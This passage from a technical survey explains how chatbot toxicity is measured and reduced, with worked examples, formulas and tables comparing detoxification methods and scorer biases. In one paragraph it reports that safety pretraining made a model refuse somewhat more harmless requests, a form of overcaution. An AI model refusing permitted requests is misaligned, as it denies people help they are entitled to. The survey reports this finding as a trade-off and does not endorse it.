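Low perplexity indicates predictable text, which is not always good. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026) detoxified four assistants by training them on their own rewritten outputs. Three of the four had better (lower) perplexity before detoxification, although they were much more toxic then. For Qwen2.5-7B, detoxification cut the share of toxic outputs from 37.1% to 13.7% but raised perplexity from 2.11 to 4.82.

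A model can also lose whole subjects with little change in its perplexity. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) proved that if a filter discards unwanted outputs but accepts every text with probability at least $\epsilon$, the loss per token on a text of $n$ tokens rises by at most $-\frac{1}{n}\ln\epsilon$. Suppose a biased filter accepts only 1% of texts that mention women. A 100-token text about a woman becomes up to 100 times less likely to appear, but its loss per token rises by at most 0.046, which increases perplexity by less than 5%.

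Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams, or sequences of $n$ words, divided by the total number. The replies "I don't know" and "I don't know either" contain seven words, four of them different, so their Distinct-1 is 4/7, or 0.57. A chatbot that repeats itself gets a low score, but random words from a dictionary would score close to 1. Scores also tend to fall as replies get longer, because common words recur. In Baheti and colleagues' tests, DialoGPT had a higher Distinct-2 than BlenderBot (0.858 against 0.523), but annotators found only 65.2% of its replies plausible in context, compared with 91.2% of BlenderBot's.

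None of these measures would catch a well-written reply that changes the subject. If a user insults the people of Milltown and the chatbot replies, "The Danube flows through ten countries," the reply is fluent, harmless and neutral, and it adds new words to the count. Automatically comparing the reply with the user's message is not a good remedy. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) describes similarity scores as a common check when a system rewrites a toxic sentence, since the new sentence should keep the old meaning. A reply should respond to the message rather than restate it, yet one that repeated the insult would score very well.

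Human ratings of relevance are less consistent than ratings of offence. The two in-house annotators had a kappa of only 0.40 for plausibility. A reply that agrees with an insult can also be rated as relevant, because "I know, right?" is a natural answer to one. BlenderBot, whose replies were the most plausible, also agreed most often with offensive comments. Researchers need to rate relevance, stance and offence separately and count the replies that pass all three tests, because a chatbot can average well on each test even when many of its replies fail one of them.

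### Bias against dialects and minority groups

Much of the research on toxic text relies on Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that has scored short texts for toxicity from 0 to 1 since 2017. The score reflects the model's confidence that a text is toxic, not how severe the insult is. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service and found that researchers had used it to filter training data, label examples and grade the resulting models, so the double error from ToxiChat also exists on a much larger scale. Perspective scores each text without the surrounding conversation, so it can't recognise text that is offensive only in context.

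Jigsaw's toxicity scorer, Perspective, makes systematic mistakes. In Jigsaw's early tests, it scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. Other scorers have similar faults. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that the open model toxic-bert gave text in African American English toxicity scores 1.8 times as high, on average, as text in standard American English. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services with five million queries. The services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. They flagged too many replies that opposed hate speech and missed hate expressed in coded language.

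Part of this comes from the training data. Abusive comments often target minorities, so a classifier can learn to treat the name of a group as a sign of abuse. Annotators may also misread a dialect they don't know. According to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), annotators with more racist beliefs tended to see less toxicity in anti-Black language and more in African American English. Majority votes don't correct such errors if most annotators share them.

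A model that learns from these scores will avoid minority dialects and mentions of minority groups as well as insults. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested this on GPT-2 in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. One method, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the network's internal values as it generates text, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in what they call White-Aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. They also compared tweets in African American English with versions of the same messages in White-Aligned English. Perplexity on the African American English tweets was about three times as high as on the White-Aligned versions with the original GPT-2, and almost 400 times as high with the strongest setting of another detoxification method.

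That extreme figure is weak evidence about a usable system, but human judgements showed a similar pattern. Crowd workers compared continuations from the detoxified models with GPT-2's, and the detoxified models did worse on topic, fluency and style after prompts in African American English than after the other prompts. These experiments tested text continuation rather than conversation, but in a chatbot the same fault would give some users less relevant answers because of how they write.

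Welbl and colleagues trained a model on only the 22% of web pages that Perspective scored at or below 0.05. For each prompt, they generated 25 continuations and checked whether any scored above 0.5. This test is strict, because a model that writes something toxic 5% of the time will fail it on 72% of prompts. The failure rate fell from 72% to 22% on tweets in African American English, and from 59% to 14% on tweets in White-Aligned English. Human annotators rated 100 continuations for each combination of model and dialect and found little difference between the dialects, so the remaining gap may come mostly from how Perspective scores them.

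Strong detoxification makes automatic toxicity scores less reliable, because it removes much of the real toxicity but leaves harmless text that the scorer mistakes for toxic. After the strongest interventions, annotators judged most continuations with a Perspective score above 0.75 to be harmless. Of the filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Lowering the score further would mainly teach a model to avoid that word.

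Similar biases appear in the methods behind newer assistants. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that automatic filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English from pre-training data. It also cites evidence that reward models, which score responses during preference training, are on average 4% less accurate on text in that dialect and often score it lower than other text.

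### The end of Perspective API

Perspective API is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December as the last day of service and says there is now less demand for a separate tool of this kind. Jigsaw stopped accepting new access requests in February and offers no direct help with moving to another service.

No single replacement for Perspective has emerged. Detoxify, one of the two detectors that disagreed about which assistant in ShareChat was worst, was trained on Jigsaw's data and so reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the underlying model without changing its name. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models that classify text according to a written policy. Developers can download them and keep a fixed version, but the results depend on the policy's wording.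 In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier has both a fixed version and a clearly stated scope. Discourse, which makes forum software, now directs its users from Perspective to general-purpose language models.

Some evidence suggests that such models would do better. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang and colleagues tested several on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct missed none of the toxic statements and wrongly flagged only 1.1% of the harmless ones, so it seldom mistook the mention of a group for toxicity. The version without instruction tuning wrongly flagged 53.2%. But the test used single statements, so it doesn't show whether the model would recognise that a reply like "Yeah, you're right" is harmful when it agrees with a toxic statement.

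Changing the scorer also breaks comparisons with earlier work. This was a problem even while Perspective was running, because Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every update. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) rescored the prompts of RealToxicityPrompts, a standard test set from 2020, with the 2023 version of Perspective. The number of prompts that counted as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. In HELM, a public ranking that then covered 37 language models, rescoring the old outputs moved one OpenAI model from 35th place to 23rd.

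Such changes can make a new detoxification method look better than it is. This happens when researchers score their own outputs today but copy a competitor's result from an older paper, and the scorer gave higher toxicity scores back then. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their models' outputs and score old and new outputs together. After December nobody will be able to do that with Perspective. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have archived its scores for 5.9 million texts, which will help researchers compare other scorers with it, but the archive can't be used to score new chatbot replies.

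## Generation conditioned on toxicity

A developer who can score replies for toxicity can also use those scores to change what a chatbot writes. Many detoxification methods share one idea: learn what toxic and non-toxic replies look like, then ask the model for the non-toxic kind. They replace the ordinary distribution of replies, $p(r \mid c)$, with the distribution of replies that are also safe. By Bayes' rule,

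$$p(r \mid c, \text{safe}) \propto p(r \mid c)\; p(\text{safe} \mid c, r)$$

where $\propto$ means "proportional to". Each reply's old probability is multiplied by the chance that the reply is safe, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. Some methods train a model to produce the left-hand side directly. Others keep the model as it is and estimate the last factor while it writes.

The outcome depends on whether the safety estimate takes the context into account. Suppose that, after the insult to the people of Milltown, a chatbot writes "Yeah, you're right" with probability 0.4, "That's unfair" with probability 0.3 and a new insult with probability 0.3. A scorer that reads only the reply might give these replies probabilities of being safe of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05. Multiplying by these scores and rescaling changes the replies' probabilities to 0.56, 0.42 and 0.02. The chatbot rarely writes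 a new insult, but it agrees with the user's insult more often than before.

### Control tokens and clean data

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, tested two ways of training a model for this purpose. Attribute conditioning, or ATCON, adds a *control token* to each training text, a label such as [SAFE] or [OFF] that tells the model which kind of text follows. When the model is in use, the developer always supplies the safe label. Domain-adaptive pretraining, or DAPT, uses no labels. The developer throws away the toxic texts and continues training on the rest. With two possible replies to the remark about Milltown, the training examples look like this:

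| Reply in the data | ATCON trains on | DAPT trains on |
|---|---|---|
| "The timetable confuses everyone" | message, [SAFE], reply | message, reply |
| "They can't tie their shoes either" | message, [OFF], reply | nothing |

Both methods use the maximum-likelihood loss, and ATCON only adds the label to the model's input. ATCON can use all the training data, and one model can write either kind of reply on request. But training also teaches the model to write toxic replies, and the single label token may have little influence when the rest of the input is hostile.

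Gehman and colleagues continued training GPT-2 on about 150,000 web documents using two methods. ATCON labels documents as toxic or non-toxic, while DAPT uses only documents selected as non-toxic. The researchers then generated 25 continuations per prompt and counted the prompts for which Perspective gave at least one continuation a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. DAPT reduced the share of such prompts much more than ATCON did. For non-toxic prompts, the share was 48% with the original GPT-2, 44% with ATCON and 23% with DAPT. For toxic prompts, it was 88%, 84% and 59%.

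### The experiments on ToxiChat

Baheti and colleagues tried both methods on conversations. Each of their three experiments used about 250,000 labelled threads drawn from a pool of 5 million. The first controlled offensiveness, the second stance, and the third both. They discarded replies that disagreed with the previous comment because they found only about 10,000 with confident labels. As a result, the models could learn to stay neutral, but the data contained no examples of objecting to an insult.

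They fine-tuned DialoGPT on each set and tested it on 500 threads that ended in an offensive comment. The classifiers and a list of profanities gave these percentages:

| Model | Type of reply requested | Profane | Offensive | Agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | any | 5.6 | 29.6 | 13.8 |
| DAPT | safe | 4.0 | 16.0 | 18.4 |
| DAPT | safe and neutral | 4.0 | 18.2 | 9.0 |
| ATCON | safe | 9.4 | 29.6 | 22.4 |
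| ATCON | neutral | 4.2 | 17.4 | 15.0 |
| ATCON | safe and neutral | 8.2 | 20.6 | 11.4 |

Training only on safe replies nearly halved the share of offensive replies but increased agreement. The example with three replies suggests that this may be partly because every other kind of reply becomes more common when insults become rarer. If none of DialoGPT's agreeing replies counted as offensive, this effect alone would raise agreement from 13.8% to about 16.5%. It can't explain why agreement rose to 22.4% for ATCON with the safe token, since the share of offensive replies didn't change.

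That version also produced more profanity than the original. DialoGPT's developers had filtered offensive phrases out of its training data, and ATCON training reintroduced some of them, because about 100,000 of the labelled replies were offensive. The neutral token seems to have reduced offence more than the safe token did. But the stance data came only from threads in which every comment was safe, so the clean data, rather than the token, may explain the reduction.

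Two annotators then judged replies to 250 offensive threads from DialoGPT, BlenderBot and the safe-and-neutral versions of DAPT and ATCON:

| Model | Offensive | Agreeing | Disagreeing | Neutral | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 26.0% | 21.2% | 7.2% | 71.6% | 65.2% |
| DAPT | 18.4% | 17.2% | 8.4% | 74.4% | 77.2% |
| ATCON | 22.8% | 21.6% | 9.2% | 69.2% | 84.0% |
| BlenderBot | 13.6% | 26.0% | 14.4% | 59.6% | 91.2% |

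The study's headline result is that its best method produced 29% fewer offensive replies and 19% less agreement with offensive comments. Both figures compare DAPT with the original DialoGPT:

$$\frac{26.0-18.4}{26.0} \approx 0.29 \qquad\qquad \frac{21.2-17.2}{21.2} \approx 0.19$$

The number of offensive replies fell from 65 to 46, and the number of agreeing replies fell from 53 to 43. If the two models' true rates of agreement were equal, a gap of ten or more replies would still appear by chance about one time in four. The evidence that DAPT reduces offence is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduces agreement.

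BlenderBot was the least offensive model but agreed most often. Besides its training on friendly conversations, one reason may be that its replies were plausible more often. If all the agreeing replies were plausible, they made up 29% of BlenderBot's plausible replies and 33% of DialoGPT's, so BlenderBot would be slightly less likely to agree when its reply was plausible. It also disagreed twice as often as DialoGPT, so its training seems to have taught it to engage with what the user said, which after an insult often means agreeing or disagreeing.

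Every test thread ended in an offensive comment, so the experiment doesn't show whether the retrained models still agree with harmless comments. DAPT has no way to limit its neutral replies to offensive contexts. ATCON could do this if the developer supplied the neutral token only after messages that a classifier flags.

### Steering the choice of each token

Retraining a large model takes a lot of compute, so other researchers change only the decoding. Gehman and colleagues tested two simple decoding methods on GPT-2. A word filter, which sets the probability of listed words to zero, reduced the share of non-toxic prompts with a toxic continuation from 48% to 43%. Vocabulary shifting, which adds a fixed bonus to the logits of tokens associated with non-toxic text, reduced it to 39%. Both methods make the same adjustment regardless of the prompt.

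Plug and Play Language Models, or PPLM, respond to the text so far. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, attached a small classifier to a frozen language model. The classifier reads the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes a text. The network stores some of these for all the earlier tokens, and PPLM changes the stored values $H$ before it picks each new token:

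$$\Delta H \leftarrow \Delta H + \alpha\, \frac{\nabla \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H)}{\lVert \nabla \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H) \rVert^{\gamma}}$$

Here $a$ is the desired attribute, such as "not toxic". The gradient $\nabla$ gives the direction in which the classifier's estimate of $a$ rises fastest, $\alpha$ sets the size of the step and $\gamma$ controls how far the formula evens out large and small gradients. PPLM repeats the step 3 to 10 times per token. On their own, these steps would soon produce nonsense that the classifier scores highly, so PPLM also penalises predictions that differ greatly from the original model's and mixes the new probabilities with the original ones.

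In Gehman and colleagues' test, PPLM produced toxic text for 17% of non-toxic prompts, compared with 23% for DAPT. But PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 for GPT-2, so they generated 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25, which gave PPLM fewer chances to produce something toxic. With 10 continuations, DAPT's figure would have been between 10% and 23%, so the test doesn't show which method is better.

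Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, found a faster way to estimate whether each possible next token is safe. They trained a small language model with control tokens, as in ATCON, but used it to guide a larger model instead of generating text from it. For each candidate token, the small model calculates how probable the text would be with the safe label and with the toxic label. If both labels are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

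$$p(\text{safe} \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{p(x_{1:t} \mid \text{safe})}{p(x_{1:t} \mid \text{safe}) + p(x_{1:t} \mid \text{toxic})}$$

where $x_{1:t}$ is the text up to and including the candidate. GeDi multiplies the large model's probability for the candidate by this value raised to a power $\omega$ greater than one, then rescales. The full method also adjusts for the length of the text and removes some of the least safe candidates.

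Suppose the text so far is equally probable with either label, and the next token has a probability of 0.02 with the safe label and 0.08 with the toxic one. Its chance of being safe is then 0.02/0.10, or 0.2. With $\omega = 2$, GeDi multiplies the token's original probability by $0.2^2 = 0.04$. For a token that is equally probable with both labels, the factor is $0.5^2 = 0.25$.

The comparison also cancels out biases unrelated to toxicity. A small model trained on film reviews will give the word "cinematic" a high probability with either label, so the word gains no advantage. The method is fast because the small model scores the whole vocabulary in two passes, whereas an ordinary classifier would have to process every candidate separately. Guiding the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 for the model alone and 3.116 for PPLM.

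DExperts applies the comparison directly to the logits. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, the expert, on 1.4 million non-toxic comments and another, the anti-expert, on 160,000 toxic ones. If $u$, $u^{+}$ and $u^{-}$ are the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, the new probabilities are

$$p = \text{softmax}\big(u + \alpha\,(u^{+} - u^{-})\big)$$

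with $\alpha = 2$ in the main experiments. A token gains if the expert favours it more than the anti-expert does, and loses in the opposite case. The method first restricts the choice to the base model's nucleus, so the two helpers can't promote a word that makes no sense.

On non-toxic prompts, DExperts reduced GPT-2 Large's rate of toxic output, again counted over 25 continuations, from 52.0% to 12.8%. GeDi reduced it to 21.7% and DAPT to 36.0%. Perplexity rose from 25.5 to 32.4 with DExperts and to 60.0 with GeDi. The contrast between the expert and the anti-expert matters more than the expert itself, because the expert alone produced toxic text for 46.4% of prompts. The anti-expert without an expert reduced the rate to 19.1%, but with a perplexity of 52.0. Toxic examples are therefore useful even though the model should never imitate them, and about 650 toxic comments were enough to match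 GeDi.

Human raters saw a smaller difference. They judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse. The human and automatic results may still be consistent, because the raters compared one randomly chosen continuation from each model, while the automatic measure uses the most toxic of 25.

### One model with two sets of logits

DExperts has to run three language models at once. In *Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space* (2022), Kwak, Kim and Hwang sought the same contrast from a single model. To build their Attribute-Discriminative Language Model (ADLM), they froze GPT-2 and added one trainable block just before its output layer, along with one vector for "toxic" and one for "non-toxic". During training, a small classifier has to identify from the block's output which vector went in, which forces the outputs for the two vectors apart.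 A further penalty protects fluency by keeping the block's most important parameters close to values learned without the classifier.

For each new token, the block runs once with each vector and produces non-toxic logits $u^{+}$ and toxic logits $u^{-}$. With $d_i = u_i^{+} - u_i^{-}$, the final logit of token $i$ is

$$u_i' = \begin{cases} u_i^{+} + \alpha\, d_i & \text{if } d_i < 0 \\ u_i^{+} & \text{if } d_i \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

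The rule lowers the tokens with higher toxic logits and leaves the others unchanged. The table applies it to three invented candidates for the first word after the insult to Milltown, with $\alpha = 1.5$, the value that Kwak and colleagues used for ToxiChat:

| Token | $u^{+}$ | $u^{-}$ | $d$ | $u'$ | Probability from $u^{+}$ | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yeah" | 2.0 | 2.2 | −0.2 | 1.7 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
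| "Maybe" | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| "Idiots" | 1.0 | 2.6 | −1.6 | −1.4 | 0.19 | 0.02 |

For "Idiots", the difference is 1.0 − 2.6 = −1.6, so the rule subtracts 1.5 × 1.6 = 2.4 and the logit falls to −1.4. The rule also lowers the logit for "Yeah" slightly, but the probability of "Yeah" still rises because the logit for "Idiots" falls far more.

ADLM's rule can penalise tokens that are less probable in the toxic version, although Kwak and colleagues describe it as suppressing tokens that are more probable there. In the example, it penalises "Yeah", which has a probability of 0.36 under the toxic logits and 0.51 under the non-toxic ones. Adding the same number to every toxic logit would change which tokens the rule penalises without changing the toxic probabilities. DExperts doesn't have this problem, because the softmax cancels any such constant. How much it matters for ADLM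 depends on whether training keeps the two sets of logits on the same scale.

On 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, ADLM had the lowest toxicity and was faster than the other decoding methods. The percentages are the prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation:

| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Seconds per 100 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 88% | 48% | 3.56 |
| ATCON | 63% | 26% | 3.56 |
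| DAPT | 47% | 19% | 3.56 |
| PPLM | 49% | 17% | 206.6 |
| GeDi | 17% | 23% | 10.45 |
| DExperts | 32% | 8% | 23.99 |
| ADLM | 12% | 4% | 5.45 |

PPLM again had only 10 draws per prompt, and both PPLM and GeDi used a larger version of GPT-2, which accounts for some of their extra time. ADLM's low toxicity came with a perplexity of 159.7, compared with 59.1 for GPT-2 and 95.6 for DExperts. Kwak and colleagues say that the increase comes mostly from incoherent text that the model generates when avoiding toxicity after toxic prompts. The 45 raters found ADLM's samples more fluent than those of GeDi and DExperts, but no more coherent. ADLM averaged 3.00 out of 5 for coherence, which the questionnaire defined as on a similar topic but not fluent.

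For conversations, Kwak and colleagues used ToxiChat and the classifiers that came with it. The last column here is the share left over after disagreement and neutral replies:

| Model | Profane | Offensive | Disagreeing | Neutral | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 46.8% | 64.2% | 11.6% | 38.2% | 50.2% |
| ATCON | 20.4% | 29.6% | 2.6% | 52.4% | 45.0% |
| DAPT | 5.8% | 10.6% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 39.0% |
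| ADLM | 1.2% | 6.8% | 0.8% | 60.4% | 38.8% |

ADLM's reduction from 64.2% to 6.8% is hard to compare with the smaller reductions Baheti and colleagues achieved, because the starting points are very different. In their automatic test, DialoGPT's replies were offensive 29.6% of the time and profane 5.6% of the time. Even the Reddit users' own replies in that test were offensive only 29.8% of the time, so DialoGPT was behaving very differently when it reached 64.2%.

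Kwak and colleagues trained on 1,400 annotated threads instead of 250,000 automatically labelled ones, and allowed replies of up to 500 tokens. DialoGPT's replies in the earlier study averaged nine words. Longer replies have more room for an offensive phrase, which may explain part of the gap between the studies. Results can be safely compared only within each study, and in that comparison ADLM has a modest advantage over DAPT (6.8% against 10.6%).

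The results on stance are less encouraging. Kwak and colleagues treat less disagreement as better, although disagreeing with an insult is usually a good reply. DialoGPT disagreed in 11.6% of cases and ADLM in 0.8%. Kwak and colleagues don't report how often the models agreed, but the classifier has only three labels, so the replies left after removing the other two should be the ones that agree. By that calculation, ADLM agreed 38.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as DAPT.

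The messages were probably offensive, so this is probably not harmless. All the percentages are multiples of 0.2, which fits Baheti and colleagues' test set of 500 offensive threads but not the 300 threads in ToxiChat's ordinary test split. If ADLM was tested on the offensive threads, it removed nearly all the rude wording and the objections but still supported more than a third of the offensive comments. On a second dataset, Sun and colleagues' collection of unsafe replies, ADLM reduced both context-sensitive and utterance-level unsafety, so it may have some effect on contextual offence.

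### Adjusting the input at test time

A method from February 2026 changes neither the model's parameters nor the way it picks tokens. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, adjust the embeddings of the prompt, the vectors that represent its tokens inside the network. Their method, TIDE, adds random noise to the embeddings, generates a continuation and checks whether its toxicity score went up or down. After $N$ such trials, it estimates the direction in which toxicity rises:

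$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\Phi(X + \mu U_i) - \Phi(X)}{\mu}\; U_i$$

Here $X$ is the set of embeddings, $\Phi(X)$ is the toxicity score of the resulting continuation, $U_i$ is random noise and $\mu$ sets its strength. The vector $g$ points towards noise that raised the score and away from noise that lowered it. TIDE moves the embeddings a small step in the opposite direction, generates again and stops once the score falls below 0.5. The changes are so slight that the adjusted embeddings still correspond to the words the user typed.

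GPT-2 Large wrote three continuations for each of 1,199 difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 63.9% to 0.3%, while perplexity rose from 4.13 to 5.53. RAD, which uses a trained reward model to adjust token probabilities, reached 4.6% at its strongest setting, with a perplexity of 7.21. DExperts reached 56.2%. The experiment used a temperature of 0.1, which concentrates nearly all the probability on a few tokens and may limit how much a method can change the output by reweighting tokens.

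The 0.3% needs a caveat because Perspective's scores were used both to guide TIDE and to evaluate it. TIDE stops once Perspective's score drops below 0.5, and the test counts scores above 0.5. TIDE did slightly worse than RAD (0.156 versus 0.134) on the average of each prompt's highest score, which doesn't depend on that threshold. Saglam and Kalogerias repeated the evaluation with Detoxify and report that TIDE still had lower toxicity than the other methods at similar perplexity, so its results don't come merely from exploiting one scorer's mistakes.

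The TIDE paper lacks a useful comparison with a program that generates many continuations and keeps one that the scorer accepts. For Llama 3.1-8B, TIDE generates 17 continuations per step, so such a program could make many attempts with the same amount of computation. TIDE's search takes up to about 9 seconds, compared with about 1 second for RAD.

The tests used text continuation, and TIDE would need a different scorer for conversations. Perspective would see only the reply, so "Yeah, you're right" would get a low toxicity score after any message, even an offensive one, and TIDE would stop before its first step. But since TIDE needs only a number from the scorer, a developer could substitute one that reads the user's message too. The search would then also find replies that the new scorer wrongly rates as harmless.

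### Filtering, rewriting or keeping toxic training text

All these methods work on a model that has already learned from toxic text. Another approach, now common, is to remove that text before pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) cites public statements by several leading developers that they filter harmful material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes automated filters for sexual content and personal data. Beam's developers also trained a separate copy of the model on safety data and combined its behaviour with that of a more capable copy.

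Filtering toxic text out of training data can also make a model worse at recognising toxicity. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports an experiment with the Pile, a large public text collection. A filter that removed the most toxic 9% reduced the resulting model's toxicity score from 88.9 to 83.3 after toxic prompts and from 44.4 to 39.9 after non-toxic prompts. The model also became about 1% worse at recognising toxic text. That loss is small, but it matters in a chatbot because a model that fails to recognise an insult may agree with it.

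Rewriting harmful text may preserve more of its content. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for harmfulness and used a language model to rewrite the harmful ones as explanations of the harm. For example, a caption for a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. They also turned the worst texts into dialogues in which an assistant politely refuses a harmful request.

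Some harmful passages remained in the data, marked with an inserted tag. A model usually reads a control token as a label and writes text to match it. Here, the model learns to predict when the harmful tag is likely to appear, and the decoding method picks tokens that make it unlikely. Together, these measures cut the success rate of attempts to get harmful output from 38.8% to 8.4%, though the model also refused somewhat more harmless requests. The result covers many kinds of dangerous requests, so it is weak evidence about insults in particular.

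*Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) proposed rewriting toxic passages while preserving their meaning. Its system, HSPD, prompts a language model to write a less toxic version of each passage. As the language model writes, a small model trained on hate speech identifies tokens to suppress, much like the anti-expert in DExperts. HSPD generates several versions and keeps the one with the best combined score for low toxicity and similarity to the original.

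Fine-tuning on the rewritten texts reduced GPT-2 XL's rate of toxic output from 54% of test prompts to 18%. The best earlier methods had reached 42%, the figure that Shao and colleagues compare with 18% in their abstract. Fine-tuning also raised perplexity from 17.5 to 21.5 and lowered the diversity score Distinct-2 from 0.43 to 0.22. Suppressing toxic tokens was essential, since texts that a model had rewritten from instructions alone reduced the toxicity rate only to 48%. Shao and colleagues used Detoxify both to help choose the rewritten texts and to score the models trained on them.

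Shao and colleagues present HSPD as a way to clean pretraining data, but they tested it by fine-tuning models already pretrained on ordinary web text. The experiment is therefore closer to DAPT with rewritten examples than to a test of pretraining on clean data. Rewriting each text separately would also leave contextual offence in a corpus of conversations. The reply "Yeah, you're right" needs no cleaning on its own, but if the rewritten message before it still expresses contempt for Milltown in politer words, the reply still agrees with that contempt.

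Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that developers should sometimes keep toxic text, because a model that knows toxicity well is easier to control later. Inside a network, a concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. When the network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, some directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap of concept $i$ with the others as

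$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length one. If the direction for toxicity has a large overlap with the direction for something useful, pushing the model away from toxicity damages the useful concept too. In a small artificial network, a rare feature's overlap fell as the training data included more examples of it.

They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. Each version was trained on the same amount of clean web text, plus enough text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts, to make up between 0% and 25% of the total. The main detoxification method was steering, which shifts the activations of selected parts of the network away from the toxic direction during generation. The table gives Perspective's toxicity score, from 0 to 100, on prompts from ToxiGen. It also gives the loss on ordinary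 web text, which measures how much general ability the model has kept. A lower loss is better.

| Treatment | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
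| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model without treatment, but less toxic after every treatment that both received. The strongest evidence is that the 4chan model was less toxic with weak steering than the clean model was with strong steering, and its loss was much lower. The benefit from supervised fine-tuning was slight. Steered models were least toxic when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan, and became more toxic above that share.

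Li and colleagues also tested an older method that writes a toxicity label before each pretraining text, which is ATCON applied from the start. It reduced toxicity from 41.4 to 19.0 on ToxiGen, but only from 31.2 to 30.1 on RealToxicityPrompts. With weak steering, the 4chan model scored 20.1 on RealToxicityPrompts, so learning from toxic text seems to have helped more reliably than labelling it.

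The argument applies only when the developer controls the later treatment. Someone who downloads the untreated model, or switches the steering off, gets a more toxic model than one trained on clean data. The experiments also used small models and single prompts. Better knowledge of toxicity could help a chatbot recognise an offensive message and avoid supporting it, but steering away from toxic wording wouldn't necessarily stop the chatbot from agreeing with the message. The same steering would apply after both harmless and offensive messages, so a test on conversations would have to measure agreement with each.

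## Making control depend on the context: the context contrastive loss

Methods such as DAPT and DExperts steer a model in the same direction for every message. Qian and Yan instead used prefixes to give DialoGPT a steering signal that changes with the message. They trained the prefixes with three losses, one of which is the context contrastive loss.

### Prefixes that steer a frozen model

The starting point for Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, was that earlier words change a model's predictions. Putting "Barack" before a gap makes "Obama" a far more likely way to fill it. Instead of searching for helpful words, they trained numbers that play the same role. In a transformer, the type of network behind these models, each layer stores two vectors for every token, and the computation for later tokens draws on them. A prefix supplies such vectors for a few positions that hold no real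 token:

$$h_i = \begin{cases} P_\theta[i] & \text{if position } i \text{ is in the prefix} \\ \text{LM}(z_i, h_{<i}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $h_i$ stands for the stored vectors at position $i$, $z_i$ is the token there, and $P_\theta$ is the table, the only part that training changes. A prefix with 0.1% as many parameters as GPT-2 worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model for turning data tables into sentences, and slightly worse for summarising news.

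A prefix trained only on wanted text gets no information about what to avoid. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Natural Language Generation with Contrastive Prefixes*, therefore trained a toxic and a non-toxic prefix together and added a discriminative loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_d = -\log \frac{p(x \mid y)}{p(x \mid y) + p(x \mid \bar{y})}$$

where $x$ is a training text, $y$ its label and $\bar{y}$ the opposite label. If a harmless comment is equally probable with both prefixes, the loss is 0.69. If it is four times as probable with the non-toxic prefix, the loss falls to 0.22.

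On 203 difficult prompts, GPT-2 produced toxic continuations 57.4% of the time. A prefix trained without the discriminative loss reduced this to 51.7%, and one trained with it reduced it to 21.7%. Perplexity rose from 37 to 79 without the loss and to 85 with it, so the contrast between the prefixes accounted for most of the drop in toxicity while making the text only slightly less fluent.

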